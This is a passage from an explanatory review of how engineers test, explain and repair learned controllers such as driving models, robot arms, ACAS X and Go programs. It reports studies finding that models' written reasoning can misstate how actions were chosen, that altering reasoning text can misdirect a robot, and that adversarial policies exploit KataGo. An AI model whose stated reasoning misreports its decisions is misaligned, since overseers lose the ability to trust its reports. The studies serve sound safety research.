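Their experiment with 200 people gave a similar result. The researchers warned half of the participants that there might be misleading cues. None of the explanation methods helped the unwarned participants detect the fault. Only one method helped those who were warned, and only when the cue was visible. That method measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user chooses, so the user must already suspect a particular cue.

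An engineer who suspects that a car relies on other cars' brake lights could therefore use a heat map to gather evidence, but heat maps of an empty road would probably not reveal this to someone who didn't already suspect it. Both studies used single pictures and methods that are now several years old. They are indirect evidence about controllers, but they weaken the argument that an explanation will reveal faults nobody was looking for.

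Later researchers used planted faults to check faithfulness tests themselves. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) modelled an experiment on *Debugging Tests*, planting a misleading cue in a network and checking whether new faithfulness tests favoured the explanation methods that best exposed the cue. If a faithfulness test fails this check, a high score on it gives an engineer little reason to choose one method over another.

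### Whether written reasoning causes the action

Some of the newest driving and robot policies write out their reasoning before they act. A driving model might produce "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", followed by a path for the car. An engineer or an injured pedestrian could read this text as an explanation without special tools, but *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such driving models, warns that the text may rationalise an action it did not cause.

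*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a model's action from reasoning that reports how the model chose it. A model could drive better after training with written reasoning and still produce text that misreports how it made its decisions.

In an early test for robots, *Fast ECoT* (2025) cut a model's reasoning short after each step and made the model act immediately. If this action differed greatly from the one after complete reasoning, the missing steps must have affected the model's choice. Notably, the action differed little even with no reasoning at all, probably because the researchers had adapted an older model that never needed written reasoning.

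In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had four driving models write out their reasoning for recorded scenes. They then edited the text, had each model produce a new path from the edited version, and measured the average distance between the old and new paths. Some edits deleted the text, while others reversed the decision, for example from passing a truck on the right to passing it on the left.

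A path might shift slightly after any change of wording, so they subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the camera images. In Alpamayo-1.5, a model from the chip company NVIDIA, rewriting the decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres caused by blanking the images.

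| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path went to the side given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 8% | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | Too few scenes to judge |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 scenes |

Each percentage is a share of the effect that blanking the cameras had. The first two models drove through one set of scenes and the Alpamayo models through another.

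AutoVLA's path matched the decision in its text in 93 per cent of scenes, but this agreement doesn't show that one caused the other. Rewriting the decision had less than half the effect of deleting all the text. AutoVLA seems to need some text before it acts, but to depend less on its content. The text and the path probably agree because both depend on the same images and driving instructions.

Rewriting the decision affected the path more in Alpamayo-1.5 than in any other model, but the model's original text gave the correct side in only 46 per cent of scenes, which is about chance. The typical endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were one centimetre apart, compared with seven metres for AutoVLA. This measure may exaggerate the contradictions, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. Even so, an investigator could not rely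 on the text to learn which way the car had planned to go.

The researchers also tested whether the text depends on the camera images. In more than 400 cases, they edited the images to remove the object that the model had given as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections. The new text no longer treated the object as present, but the path did not always change to match the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason for moving right. When the researchers removed the truck, the model wrote that it would move left for another vehicle but produced roughly the same path as before.

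A larger comparison also found little connection between how well models explain and how well they drive. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions about cause and effect in traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The correlation between accuracy on the questions and error in the predicted paths was only −0.1, though with 13 models the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship. The model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions.

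In one scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with text that called for quite different behaviour, and the path did not change. This result seems to conflict with the 19 per cent effect that Manalu and colleagues measured, but their figure is better evidence about the model because it is an average over many scenes.

Written reasoning strongly affects what some controllers do. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot arm whose model writes its reasoning before each short burst of movement. They changed the objects named in the instruction or the reasoning, so that "turn on the stove" became, for example, "turn on the cream cheese box". The arm made 600 attempts across ten tasks under each condition.

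| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Altered to name the wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct reasoning inserted | 59.3% |

Inserting correct reasoning raised success from 11.5 to 59.3 per cent, with gains on all ten tasks, although the instruction was still wrong. The text therefore influenced the robot's actions rather than merely describing actions that the model had already chosen. But success remained 38 percentage points below normal, and the researchers had predicted a gap of only 5 to 15 points. An operator who corrected this robot's reasoning could not count on correcting its behaviour. The text's influence is also a risk, because anyone able to alter the text could misdirect the arm.

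These ten tasks all took place in the same scene, so the arm could learn its goal only from words. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene determined more of what the arm had to do, altering the reasoning lowered performance by only 3 to 6 percentage points. This may help explain the weak effects in driving models, since the road and traffic largely determine where a car can go. Developers therefore cannot test written reasoning in one situation and assume it is equally faithful in others.

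Developers can try to train models to produce more faithful reasoning. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model to judge whether a driving model's description of the scene, justification, decision and path were consistent with one another, and rewarded the driving model for consistency. On German roads that were not in its training data, 61 per cent of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43 per cent for a version trained only to predict accurate paths. The more consistent model's paths were about 4 per cent less accurate.

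Consistency does not prove that the text caused the path, as AutoVLA shows, and the researchers acknowledge this limit. They also tested their model on 66 scenes after using AI to add sudden hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. It recognised the hazard and drove accordingly in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), against 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. This difference is too small to show that the training helped. All the models did badly. One generated text about slowing down for a cyclist, then a planned path that sped up. None had been trained on AI-generated images, so they may do better with real hazards.

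### Experiments with people looking for flaws

The best result for explanations comes from a study of a policy that played the arcade game Space Invaders. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Olson and colleagues (2021) planted a flaw by hiding the pixels that showed the position of the policy's own ship. Counterfactual images, which showed how the game would have to change for the policy to act differently, raised the rate at which non-experts identified the flaw from 57 to 90 per cent.

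Counterfactual images suit this flaw well because a viewer who compares enough of them may notice that the ship's position makes no difference to what the policy does. But the policy could not see its own ship at all, and more than half of the answers were right even without the images. People would have far fewer chances to notice a fault that appears only when a ladder lies on an empty road.

People may do better if they can choose what to look at. ASQ-IT, a tool from Amitai and colleagues (2024), lets users ask for examples of a policy's behaviour, study them and ask again. In a user study, it helped people identify faulty behaviour. In a second study, however, some participants only watched short clips that another tool, HIGHLIGHTS, had picked as the policy's most important moments. Their first guesses about the policy were correct more often than those of the ASQ-IT users, who gained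 an advantage only after several rounds of checking.

People need some idea of what might be wrong before they can ask a useful question, much as participants in the X-ray and dog studies needed a warning. Wu and colleagues (2022) found a similar difficulty with a tool that lets users edit a policy's inputs and see how its behaviour changes. The tool helped people spot abnormal behaviour, but they often did not know which input to edit first. An engineer might therefore do best to watch a selection of important moments first, then use a tool like ASQ-IT to test any suspicions.

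In other experiments, people predict a policy's behaviour, a skill that safety drivers need more than engineers do. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people how two simulated robots moved around a grid. One was a taxi that delivered packages and lost points for driving through mud. Narayan showed the mud as plain yellow squares so that participants had to learn the policy rather than guess it from common sense.

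Earlier lessons of this kind had shown people only correct behaviour, which seemed to limit how well they could learn complicated policies. Narayan showed some participants the robot making a mistake and asked them to correct it and explain their reasoning. This helped them remember the policy over time. For safety drivers, who may go weeks without having to take over, that could matter more than a good score straight after training. But the robots here had only a handful of actions, and remembering a simple policy is much easier than predicting a car in traffic.

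### Measuring usefulness by repair

These experiments used different flaws, tasks and participants, so nobody can use them to rank the methods. In August 2026, Rachum and colleagues proposed EvalXRL, a benchmark that would compare explanation methods on the same broken controllers. Its premise is that someone who understands a mechanism should be able to fix it. The benchmark has no results yet.

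The researchers would first break a controller in a known way. In a simulated data centre, for example, they might make a temperature sensor read 5°C too high, or train the cooling policy on summer weather and run it in winter. A coding agent, which is a language model that can write and run software, would then try to repair the controller with the help of one explanation method. It could use the method repeatedly, retrain the controller and submit a new version. A separate program, which the agent could not alter, would run the repaired controller and calculate a score:

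repair score = (repaired performance − broken performance) ÷ (sound performance − broken performance)

Suppose the broken cooling controller scores 40 points, a sound one scores 100, and the repaired one scores 85. The repair score is (85 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40) = 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75, so the agent recovered three-quarters of the lost performance.

Not all of that can be credited to the explanation method, because a good coding agent might find the fault by reading the code and running tests. The researchers would therefore have the agent repair the same controller without any explanation method. If that repair reached 76 points, its repair score would be 0.60, and the method's contribution would be 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. This is close to the comparison needed to settle whether understanding adds anything to testing, at least for repairing known failures. The researchers plan to repeat each repair at least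 six times, since a difference of 0.15 between two single attempts could easily be luck.

Another comparison would give the coding agent a plain description of the fault. If its repairs still scored well below 1, the remaining difficulty would be in making the repair, and better explanations would probably not help much.

Rachum and colleagues predict that some explanation methods will make repairs worse, even when the explanations are true. Suppose the data centre's sensor reads 5°C too high, so the controller wastes energy on cooling. A faithful attribution shows that the controller responds mainly to that sensor, but a sound controller would too. If the coding agent treats this reliance on the sensor as the fault and retrains the controller to pay less attention to temperature, the controller may fail to cool servers that are overheating. Without the explanation, the agent might have checked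 the sensor first.

If the agent's repair reduced performance from 40 to 34, the formula would give (34 − 40) ÷ 60 = −0.1. The main repair score is limited to between 0 and 1, so it would be 0 and would not show the damage. The researchers therefore also plan to report the score without those limits.

Research on auditing language models has found a similar gap between promising tools and useful results. According to Rachum and colleagues, AuditBench (2026) found that tools that did well in isolation often failed to help an AI investigator, and Pando (2026) found that most methods that look inside a model did no better than prompting it on the same budget.

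EvalXRL would test explanations on a coding agent, which reads text literally and may get little from a heat map that helps a person, or benefit from one that doesn't. The agent may also recognise standard faults from its training data. And because the researchers would plant every fault, a method could score well but help little with the faults that occur in working controllers. They propose interviewing about a dozen experienced programmers to see whether people judge the explanations as the agent does. Until then, they see the benchmark as a way to filter out weak methods, not as a substitute for studies with people.

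## Searching for unreported faults and repairing them

An engineer looking for a hidden vulnerability has no recorded failure to work from, so must first decide where to look. Engineers usually run the controller in as many situations as possible. The main argument for also reading its logic is that reading a rule lets them check every situation to which it applies, while each test checks only one.

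Suppose the engineer finds this rule in a car's controller: "if no brake lights are on nearby, ignore objects lower than 20 centimetres". The engineer can tell from the rule that the car is unsafe on every empty road, at any speed, whether the object is a ladder or a plank. A test would reveal the fault only if it included a low object on an empty road. The engineer would then know about one crash and would need more tests to learn whether the darkness, the road or the ladder had caused it.

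### How far a car must drive to prove itself

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers. Their report, *Driving to Safety*, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If deaths happen at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r, the cars must drive so far that a rate of r would leave only a 5 per cent chance of a clean record:

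e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. One death during that time would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

The required mileage is easier to reach now than it was in 2016. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in late 2025, 275 million miles takes under three years. But the calculation holds only if the controller stays the same throughout, and companies release new software much more often than every three years. It also covers only the overall death rate. Showing with the same confidence that one particular fault kills less than once in a billion miles would take three billion miles.

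An invented example shows when reading should do better than testing. If a fault appears in a fraction p of test scenes, the chance that n scenes expose it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears in one scene in a million, testing 100,000 scenes has a 9.5 per cent chance of exposing it. An engineer could also look for the fault by reading a simplified copy of the policy. If the copy has a 60 per cent chance of containing the fault, and the engineer has a 50 per cent chance of recognising it when it is there, reading has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. If the fault appeared in one scene in a thousand, testing would almost certainly find it, while reading would still have a 30 per cent chance.

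Reading therefore works better for rare faults, unless their rarity also makes them harder to copy or recognise, as it often does.

### What a reader can miss

Someone reading a controller's rules finds only the faults they recognise. A rule such as "Brake more gently on a wet road" might be a fault or a sensible precaution against skidding. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where nobody can state exactly what the correct output would be. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing learned policies, treats it as a central difficulty for such policies.

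Engineers can test for some faults without knowing exactly how hard a car should brake, because they may still know how its braking should change from one scene to another. Testers call this kind of requirement a metamorphic relation. It specifies how two outputs must be related when their inputs are related in a certain way. For example, a car should brake at least as hard for a ladder when the neighbouring car's brake lights are off as when they are on. The controller with the brake-light fault slowed at 4.5 metres per second squared with the lights on and 0.5 with them off, so it would fail this test.

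Somebody still has to think of the relation. *Gimitest* also warns that a correct program must satisfy such relations, but satisfying them does not prove the program correct. A controller that never braked would pass the brake-light test, because its braking would be zero in both scenes.

The readable copy may also leave the fault out. Researchers usually train these copies on recorded behaviour, which contains few rare situations. Even VIPER, which gives extra weight to states where a mistake would have serious consequences, can only weight states that it has visited.

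Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, measured how accurately a graph summarised the policy of a controller that steers a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal. Each node was a group of similar situations, and each arrow was an action. The graph matched 63.4 per cent of the controller's actions in normal operation. When the researchers made a graph of the same controller under attack, it matched only 42.8 per cent. The summary an engineer would rely on was therefore less accurate in the conditions where the robot was most likely to fail.

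### Extending a controller's own rules

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, used metamorphic relations to get more out of the rules they extracted. Their method, LEGIBLE, looks for good decisions that a policy makes in one situation but not in equivalent ones. They tried it on neural networks that play PAC-Man and on others that drive in simulated traffic. It works in four steps:

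1. Record 600 runs and find short rules for when the policy takes or avoids each action.
2. Keep a rule only if it is right at least 90 per cent of the time and applies in at least 1 per cent of recorded situations.
3. Use relations supplied by a person to extend each rule. In PAC-Man, a rule about going north also becomes a rule about going east, south and west.
4. Run the policy again while enforcing each extended set of rules, and see whether its reward rises.

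If enforcing a rule significantly raises a policy's score, the policy has a weakness. One PAC-Man policy had learned not to go north when there was a wall and no food in that direction. Enforcing the same rule in all four directions raised its score, so the policy had not fully learned the rule for the other three.

The second step would probably discard a rule about ladders on empty roads because it applies so rarely. The third step can make up for this if a rule about common objects extends to rare ones.

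Tappler and colleagues compared these rules with random ones of similar length. On the PAC-Man levels, between 8 and 16 per cent of the extended sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4 per cent of the random sets. In driving, however, random rules did better in three of the five tasks. In one of these, merging onto a motorway, they revealed weaknesses 24 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the non-random rules. The relations chosen for driving may have been poor, or the policies may have had faults that the relations did not cover. But when a random rule helps, it gives an engineer less idea of why.

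The researchers then combined the useful rules and enforced them without retraining the network. For comparison, they also trained policies for twice as long.

| Task | Original reward | Twice the training | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, full-size level with capsules | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 |
| Motorway, "fast" version | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 |
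| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The rules raised the average reward in all eleven tasks, and by more than the extra training did. This is some of the best evidence that reading a policy can lead directly to a repair. But a higher reward in a driving task does not necessarily mean fewer crashes, because the reward also depends on the car's speed. The engineers would have to count the crashes separately.

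### Searching without looking inside

The main alternative to reading a controller is to run a program that searches for its failures while treating it as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes three goals for this search: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen. These programs can test systems that are too large to analyse mathematically, but they may need an impractically large or even infinite number of samples to prove that there are no failures.

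Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for the likeliest failures of prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two aircraft came within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically. Their search program used reinforcement learning to choose how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice. It collected points as follows:

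- a bonus if the flight ended in a near-collision
- otherwise, a penalty equal to the distance between the aircraft at their closest
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability that a pilot would fly that way

The distance penalty guides the search towards close approaches even before it has found a failure. The logarithms favour ordinary flying by penalising unlikely manoeuvres. For example, one manoeuvre that pilots make one time in 100 adds ln 0.01 = −4.6 points, while three manoeuvres, each made one time in 20, add a total of 3 × ln 0.05 = −9.0. If both lead to a near-collision, the search ranks the first higher.

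The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison, random sampling found none when given the same computing time as the search. The researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, so the 18 per cent is not an estimate of real risk.

They also looked for cases in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was replacing, did not. A search of 2,700 encounters produced 28 such flight paths. The opposite search, for cases where only TCAS failed, produced 39. An engineer could use the same method to compare a new release with the previous one.

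Designers who find a failure must still decide whether to repair it. In some of the near-collisions, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly climbed or dived towards the other. ACAS X could intervene earlier in such encounters, but it would then give pilots more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues judged these manoeuvres so rare that designers had to weigh the benefit of intervening earlier against the extra alerts.

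The search also found a fault in encounters between three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. With three aircraft, each can receive conflicting messages from the other two. The system then gave all three the same instruction, so they kept closing in without separating vertically. The search found this failure without any information about the coordination rule, but identifying the cause took people who understood the logic. When the researchers reported the failure, the developers recognised it as a known problem and could explain how it arose.

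The same kind of search has also found failures in other aviation software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes a search for errors in the paths predicted by a commercial flight-management system under development. The search found more failures, and more probable ones, than the methods it was compared with.

Somebody also has to define what counts as a failure for a search program, and a poor definition wastes the search. A program that gets points simply for making a self-driving car crash can have another car swerve into it. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Vulnerability Discovery for Autonomous Driving with Hazard Arbitration Reward*, tried to find crashes that the tested car could have avoided. Their program controlled the surrounding cars and gained 10 points for a crash, but lost 10.5 if one of its own cars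 changed lanes, accelerated or braked too sharply, so causing a crash with a single aggressive move lowered its score. On a simulated motorway, two cars controlled by the program made one learned driving policy crash in 28 per cent of attempts and another in only 2 per cent.

This definition would still miss some faults. If a car stops before the ladder only because it is responding to its neighbour's brake lights, the search counts that as a success, although an engineer who read the rule would object to the rule.

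### Turning hundreds of failures into a few rules

A search can find more failures than engineers can examine. In *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2017) sorted the results of stress tests on an earlier ACAS X prototype. They had 10,000 simulated encounters, 863 of which ended in a near mid-air collision. The data for each encounter consisted of 77 measurements, such as altitude and the current advice to the pilot, taken every second for 50 seconds.

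They sorted the encounters with a decision tree, but an ordinary tree asks about one measurement at one moment. It would treat the same manoeuvre at 20 seconds and at 25 seconds as two different things. The researchers instead allowed questions about the whole flight, such as whether "at some point" an advisory was active while the pilot was responding, or whether the climb rate stayed below a limit "for all time". To choose each question, their program tried to minimise this score:

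score = w₁ × how mixed the two resulting groups are + w₂ × length of the question

A good question separates near-collisions from safe encounters and is short enough to read. The weights w₁ and w₂ balance these aims.

One resulting tree had 16 groups, six of them made up of near-collisions. In one group, one aircraft accelerated towards the other just before they passed. In a second, the aircraft crossed in altitude with no advisory active, seemed to be separating, and then turned back towards each other. In a third, they crossed while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory. By the time both pilots followed their advisories, the advice was bringing the aircraft closer together.

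An engineer can review six rules much more easily than 863 flights, and can consider whether one change would prevent all the encounters in a group. The groups also show where a repair isn't worth making. The first group contained only two encounters, and no reasonable system could have prevented them in the time available.

The trees classified about 95.9 per cent of new encounters correctly. Always predicting "no near-collision" would have been right 91.4 per cent of the time, which makes the trees' score less impressive. An ordinary decision tree scored 93.8 per cent. The results informed the development of ACAS X, but it isn't clear which changes they led to.

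These rules describe the flights in which ACAS X failed, not the system's internal logic, and cover only failures the search had already found.

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined the two stages of finding individual crashes and grouping them by making their program search for readable descriptions of failures from the start. They tested a simulated car turning left across traffic and approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The method found more failures, and more likely ones, than a standard technique for sampling rare events.

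### Finding the moments that decide an outcome

EDGE and StateMask present methods for finding the decisive moments in a run, and use these methods first to make controllers fail and then to repair them.

*EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains a separate model to predict the final result of a game from the recorded states and actions, so it does not need access to the controller's network. The last stage of this model gives each moment a weight, and a large weight means the moment contributed a lot to the prediction. The model also accounts for similarities between moments and between whole games.

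Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, intervened in the games instead. They trained a second network to replace as many of the controller's actions as possible with random ones while keeping the total reward about the same. The moments when it left the controller's action unchanged were the important ones. In Pong, for example, it could move the paddle at random while the ball was flying away, but not as the ball arrived. Across ten games, its replacements changed the reward by an average of 5.2 per cent.

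Both teams then tested their methods in two ways. In the "attack", they forced the controller to act at random at the moments their method had picked. In the repair, they replayed lost games up to the important moments and looked for better actions. Guo and colleagues tried random actions and stored in a table any that led to a win, and the controller used this table when it reached nearly the same state again. Cheng and colleagues retrained the controller from those moments onwards.

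| Method and game | Change in win rate under attack (percentage points) | Change after repair (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| EDGE: Pong | −65.5 | +2.8 |
| EDGE: runner against blocker | −35.1 | +2.9 |
| EDGE: penalty kicks | −43.5 | +1.2 |
| StateMask: Pong | −84.9 | +1.9 |
| StateMask: runner against blocker | −35.9 | +2.4 |
| StateMask: Connect 4 | −35.4 | +2.4 |
| StateMask: DouDizhu, a card game | −29.9 | +0.5 |

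The attacks worked, but they are weak evidence of hidden vulnerabilities. Any goalkeeper would let in more goals if forced to jump at random just as the ball arrived. The methods found moments when a mistake would have serious consequences, but the controller does not necessarily make mistakes at those moments. An engineer could use the methods to decide where to test most thoroughly.

The repairs are closer to what an engineer needs, but their effects were small, partly because these controllers already played well and had little room to improve. EDGE's advantage over other explanation methods was also uneven. In Pong, its attack cut the win rate by 65 points, while the best rival method's attack cut it by 30. In the other two games, the gap was only one or two points.

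The figures for EDGE also depend heavily on who ran it and how. When Cheng and colleagues tested it on the runner-and-blocker game, the attack cut the win rate by only 2.6 points and the repair added 0.1. They attacked a fixed share of moments and repaired the controller by retraining, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from EDGE's developers. But an engineer should be wary of choosing either method based on its developers' own tests.

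Guo and colleagues got a much larger improvement when an explanation gave them an idea of what was wrong. In another version of the runner-and-blocker game, an opponent had learned to beat the runner by falling over in odd ways, which made the runner fall too. EDGE gave these movements high weights in games the runner lost and lower weights in games it won. The researchers guessed that the movements were distracting the runner, so they hid the opponent from it at those moments. The runner's win rate rose by 35.3 points, compared with 25.4 for the best rival method. Hiding other road users from a car would be dangerous, but the experiment did test a specific idea about the cause of the fault.

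*xSRL* added estimates of risk to its graph. It trained one function to predict how much future reward each action would bring and another to predict how likely the action was to lead to a collision. It then forced the robot to take harmful actions in states that the graph marked as risky. When it attacked half of those states, the robot's safety score fell by about 72 per cent.

The researchers repaired the robot by adding a shield. Whenever the estimated risk of an action went above a limit, a separate policy trained for safety chose a different action. The most effective version kept the robot much safer under attack without retraining the original policy. But the original policy still had the fault, so the robot's safety depended on the shield detecting the danger each time.

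Shefin and colleagues also asked 270 people to predict what the robot would do, why, and whether it would succeed. When the robot had no shield, people given the graph with risk estimates were right 60.4 per cent of the time, as often as people given the graph alone. The risk estimates seem to have helped the developers build a shield more than they helped participants anticipate failures.

### Editing a network to test an explanation

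Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over hazards to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time, so the network cannot memorise the route. The researchers identified internal features that responded to objects such as buzzsaws and enemies, and traced how these features affected the network's choices.

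The features helped explain why the character sometimes died. One failure happened because an obstacle was temporarily hidden from view. Sometimes a feature also responded to something that wasn't there, but too briefly to change what the character did.

The researchers then edited the network by hand so that it would no longer respond to one type of hazard. If they had understood the features correctly, the character should die more often from that hazard and otherwise play much as before, and it did. The edit was a demanding test of their understanding rather than a repair, since it made the controller worse on purpose. An edit based on a merely plausible explanation about buzzsaws would probably have damaged the character's play in other ways or had no effect.

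An engineer who understood a car's controller equally well could, in principle, weaken its dependence on brake lights. But CoinRun has only a few kinds of object, and they always look much the same. The aviation software was tested in a simulator, and all the other experiments used games or simple simulations.

### The weakness in superhuman Go programs

The strongest counterexample to the claim that people must understand a controller to find its faults comes from the board game Go. In 2022, KataGo was the best publicly available Go program and played far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

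KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while their adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but had no access to the numbers inside the network. It played early, weaker versions first and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

The adversary first won almost on a technicality, by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers repaired this fault with a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The rule hardly changed KataGo's strength.

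They then repeated the search and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo did not respond to the danger in time. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired version when KataGo did not look ahead. It won 95.7 per cent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72 per cent against the original KataGo examining ten million positions.

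The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it had found a specific weakness in KataGo using less than 14 per cent of the program's training computation. KataGo's games against itself had not removed the weakness, and nobody had found it by studying the network. Strong human players learned the trick by studying the examples the search produced, and could then beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

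Knowing how to reproduce the failure did not tell anyone how to repair it. KataGo's training was later changed to include games against such attacks, but Wang and colleagues beat the retrained program too. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three repairs:

- training on positions that people had constructed to show the trick
- repeatedly training a new adversary and then retraining the program against it
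- using a different type of neural network

Some of these protected the program against known attacks, but none against a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks were further variations on the ring.

The third repair, a Go program built on a transformer, also tested an explanation for the weakness. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, so it might fail to recognise a group that closes into a ring. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, can connect distant points directly. The new program still had the weakness, so the explanation was at best incomplete.

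The Go case supports using automated search to find unknown faults, at least where a program can easily play millions of games and the rules define losing. It also shows why engineers want a better diagnosis. They had thousands of examples of the failure and could describe it in a sentence, but they didn't know what in the network caused it, so they could only retrain the network and hope that this fixed the fault.

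### Whether publishing the logic helps attackers

If reading a controller's logic helps engineers find faults, it could help attackers find them too. An attacker might learn from a published rule which unusual situation to create, and so avoid a long search.

Keeping a controller's logic secret only partly protects it. EDGE worked from recorded states, actions and results, without access to the network. The attack on KataGo required outputs from its network, but the same strategy also worked against other Go programs that the adversary had not trained against. An attacker may therefore be able to exploit a controller without seeing its code, and a weakness in one company's product may exist in another's.

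Access to a working copy of a controller may matter more than an explanation of it. Anybody could download KataGo and play against it as often as they liked, but a person watching a robotaxi from the pavement sees only a few of its decisions and can't restart the scene. A company could explain in general terms how its cars decide when to brake and still keep its software and simulator private.

The effect of disclosure also depends on how quickly the company can repair a fault. Waymo updated its whole fleet within two weeks of first releasing its school-bus fix, so a description published afterwards gave attackers little to use. A detailed account of an unrepaired fault is more dangerous, and repair can fail despite determined attempts, as it did with the Go programs.

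Secrecy keeps out people who would report faults as well as people who would exploit them. Outside researchers found KataGo's weakness because they could test the program freely. A company that does not want to give everyone that freedom can give it to regulators and independent testers, and wait to publish the details of a fault until the repaired software is running.

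## Giving operators, regulators and the public grounds for trust

People who did not build a controller have to decide how far to rely on it. A good explanation should help them calibrate their trust, so that they rely on the controller more where it is reliable and less where it is not. An explanation that persuades people to trust a bad controller does harm, even if they like the explanation.

Omeiza and colleagues report that the most common definition of trust in automation comes from Lee and See, who define it as the attitude that an automated system will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance, which is what the person does, such as looking away from the road. The two can differ, since a tired safety driver may stop watching a car he distrusts, and a nervous one may keep her foot over the brake in a car she believes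 is safe. People who trust a system too much use it for things it cannot do, and people who trust it too little give up benefits it could offer.

### Measuring calibration

Researchers can measure calibration by comparing how often people rely on a controller when it is right and when it is wrong. Suppose several similar safety drivers face the same 100 situations in a simulator. The car would handle 80 of them correctly and fail in the other 20, a far worse record than any real robotaxi's. One driver gets no explanation. The others are first told either that "the car brakes for objects in its path" (explanation A) or that "the car can miss low objects when no other traffic is nearby" (explanation B).

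| | Relies when the car is right | Relies when the car is wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 25 points |
| Explanation A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 5 points |
| Explanation B | 68 of 80 (85%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 65 points |

Explanation A raises the number of situations in which the driver relies on the car from 70 to 94, so it would probably score higher on a questionnaire about trust. Explanation B raises the number only to 72, but the driver now relies on the car mostly when that reliance is warranted.

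Counting correct decisions can also mislead. Without an explanation, the driver makes 70 correct decisions, relying on the car 60 times when it is right and taking over 10 times when it is wrong. With explanation A, the total rises to 78 because the driver makes 16 fewer needless takeovers, but the driver also misses 18 of the car's mistakes instead of 10. Researchers should report the two error rates separately, because a needless takeover may only annoy a passenger, but a missed mistake could kill somebody.

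### Air traffic controllers watching two programs

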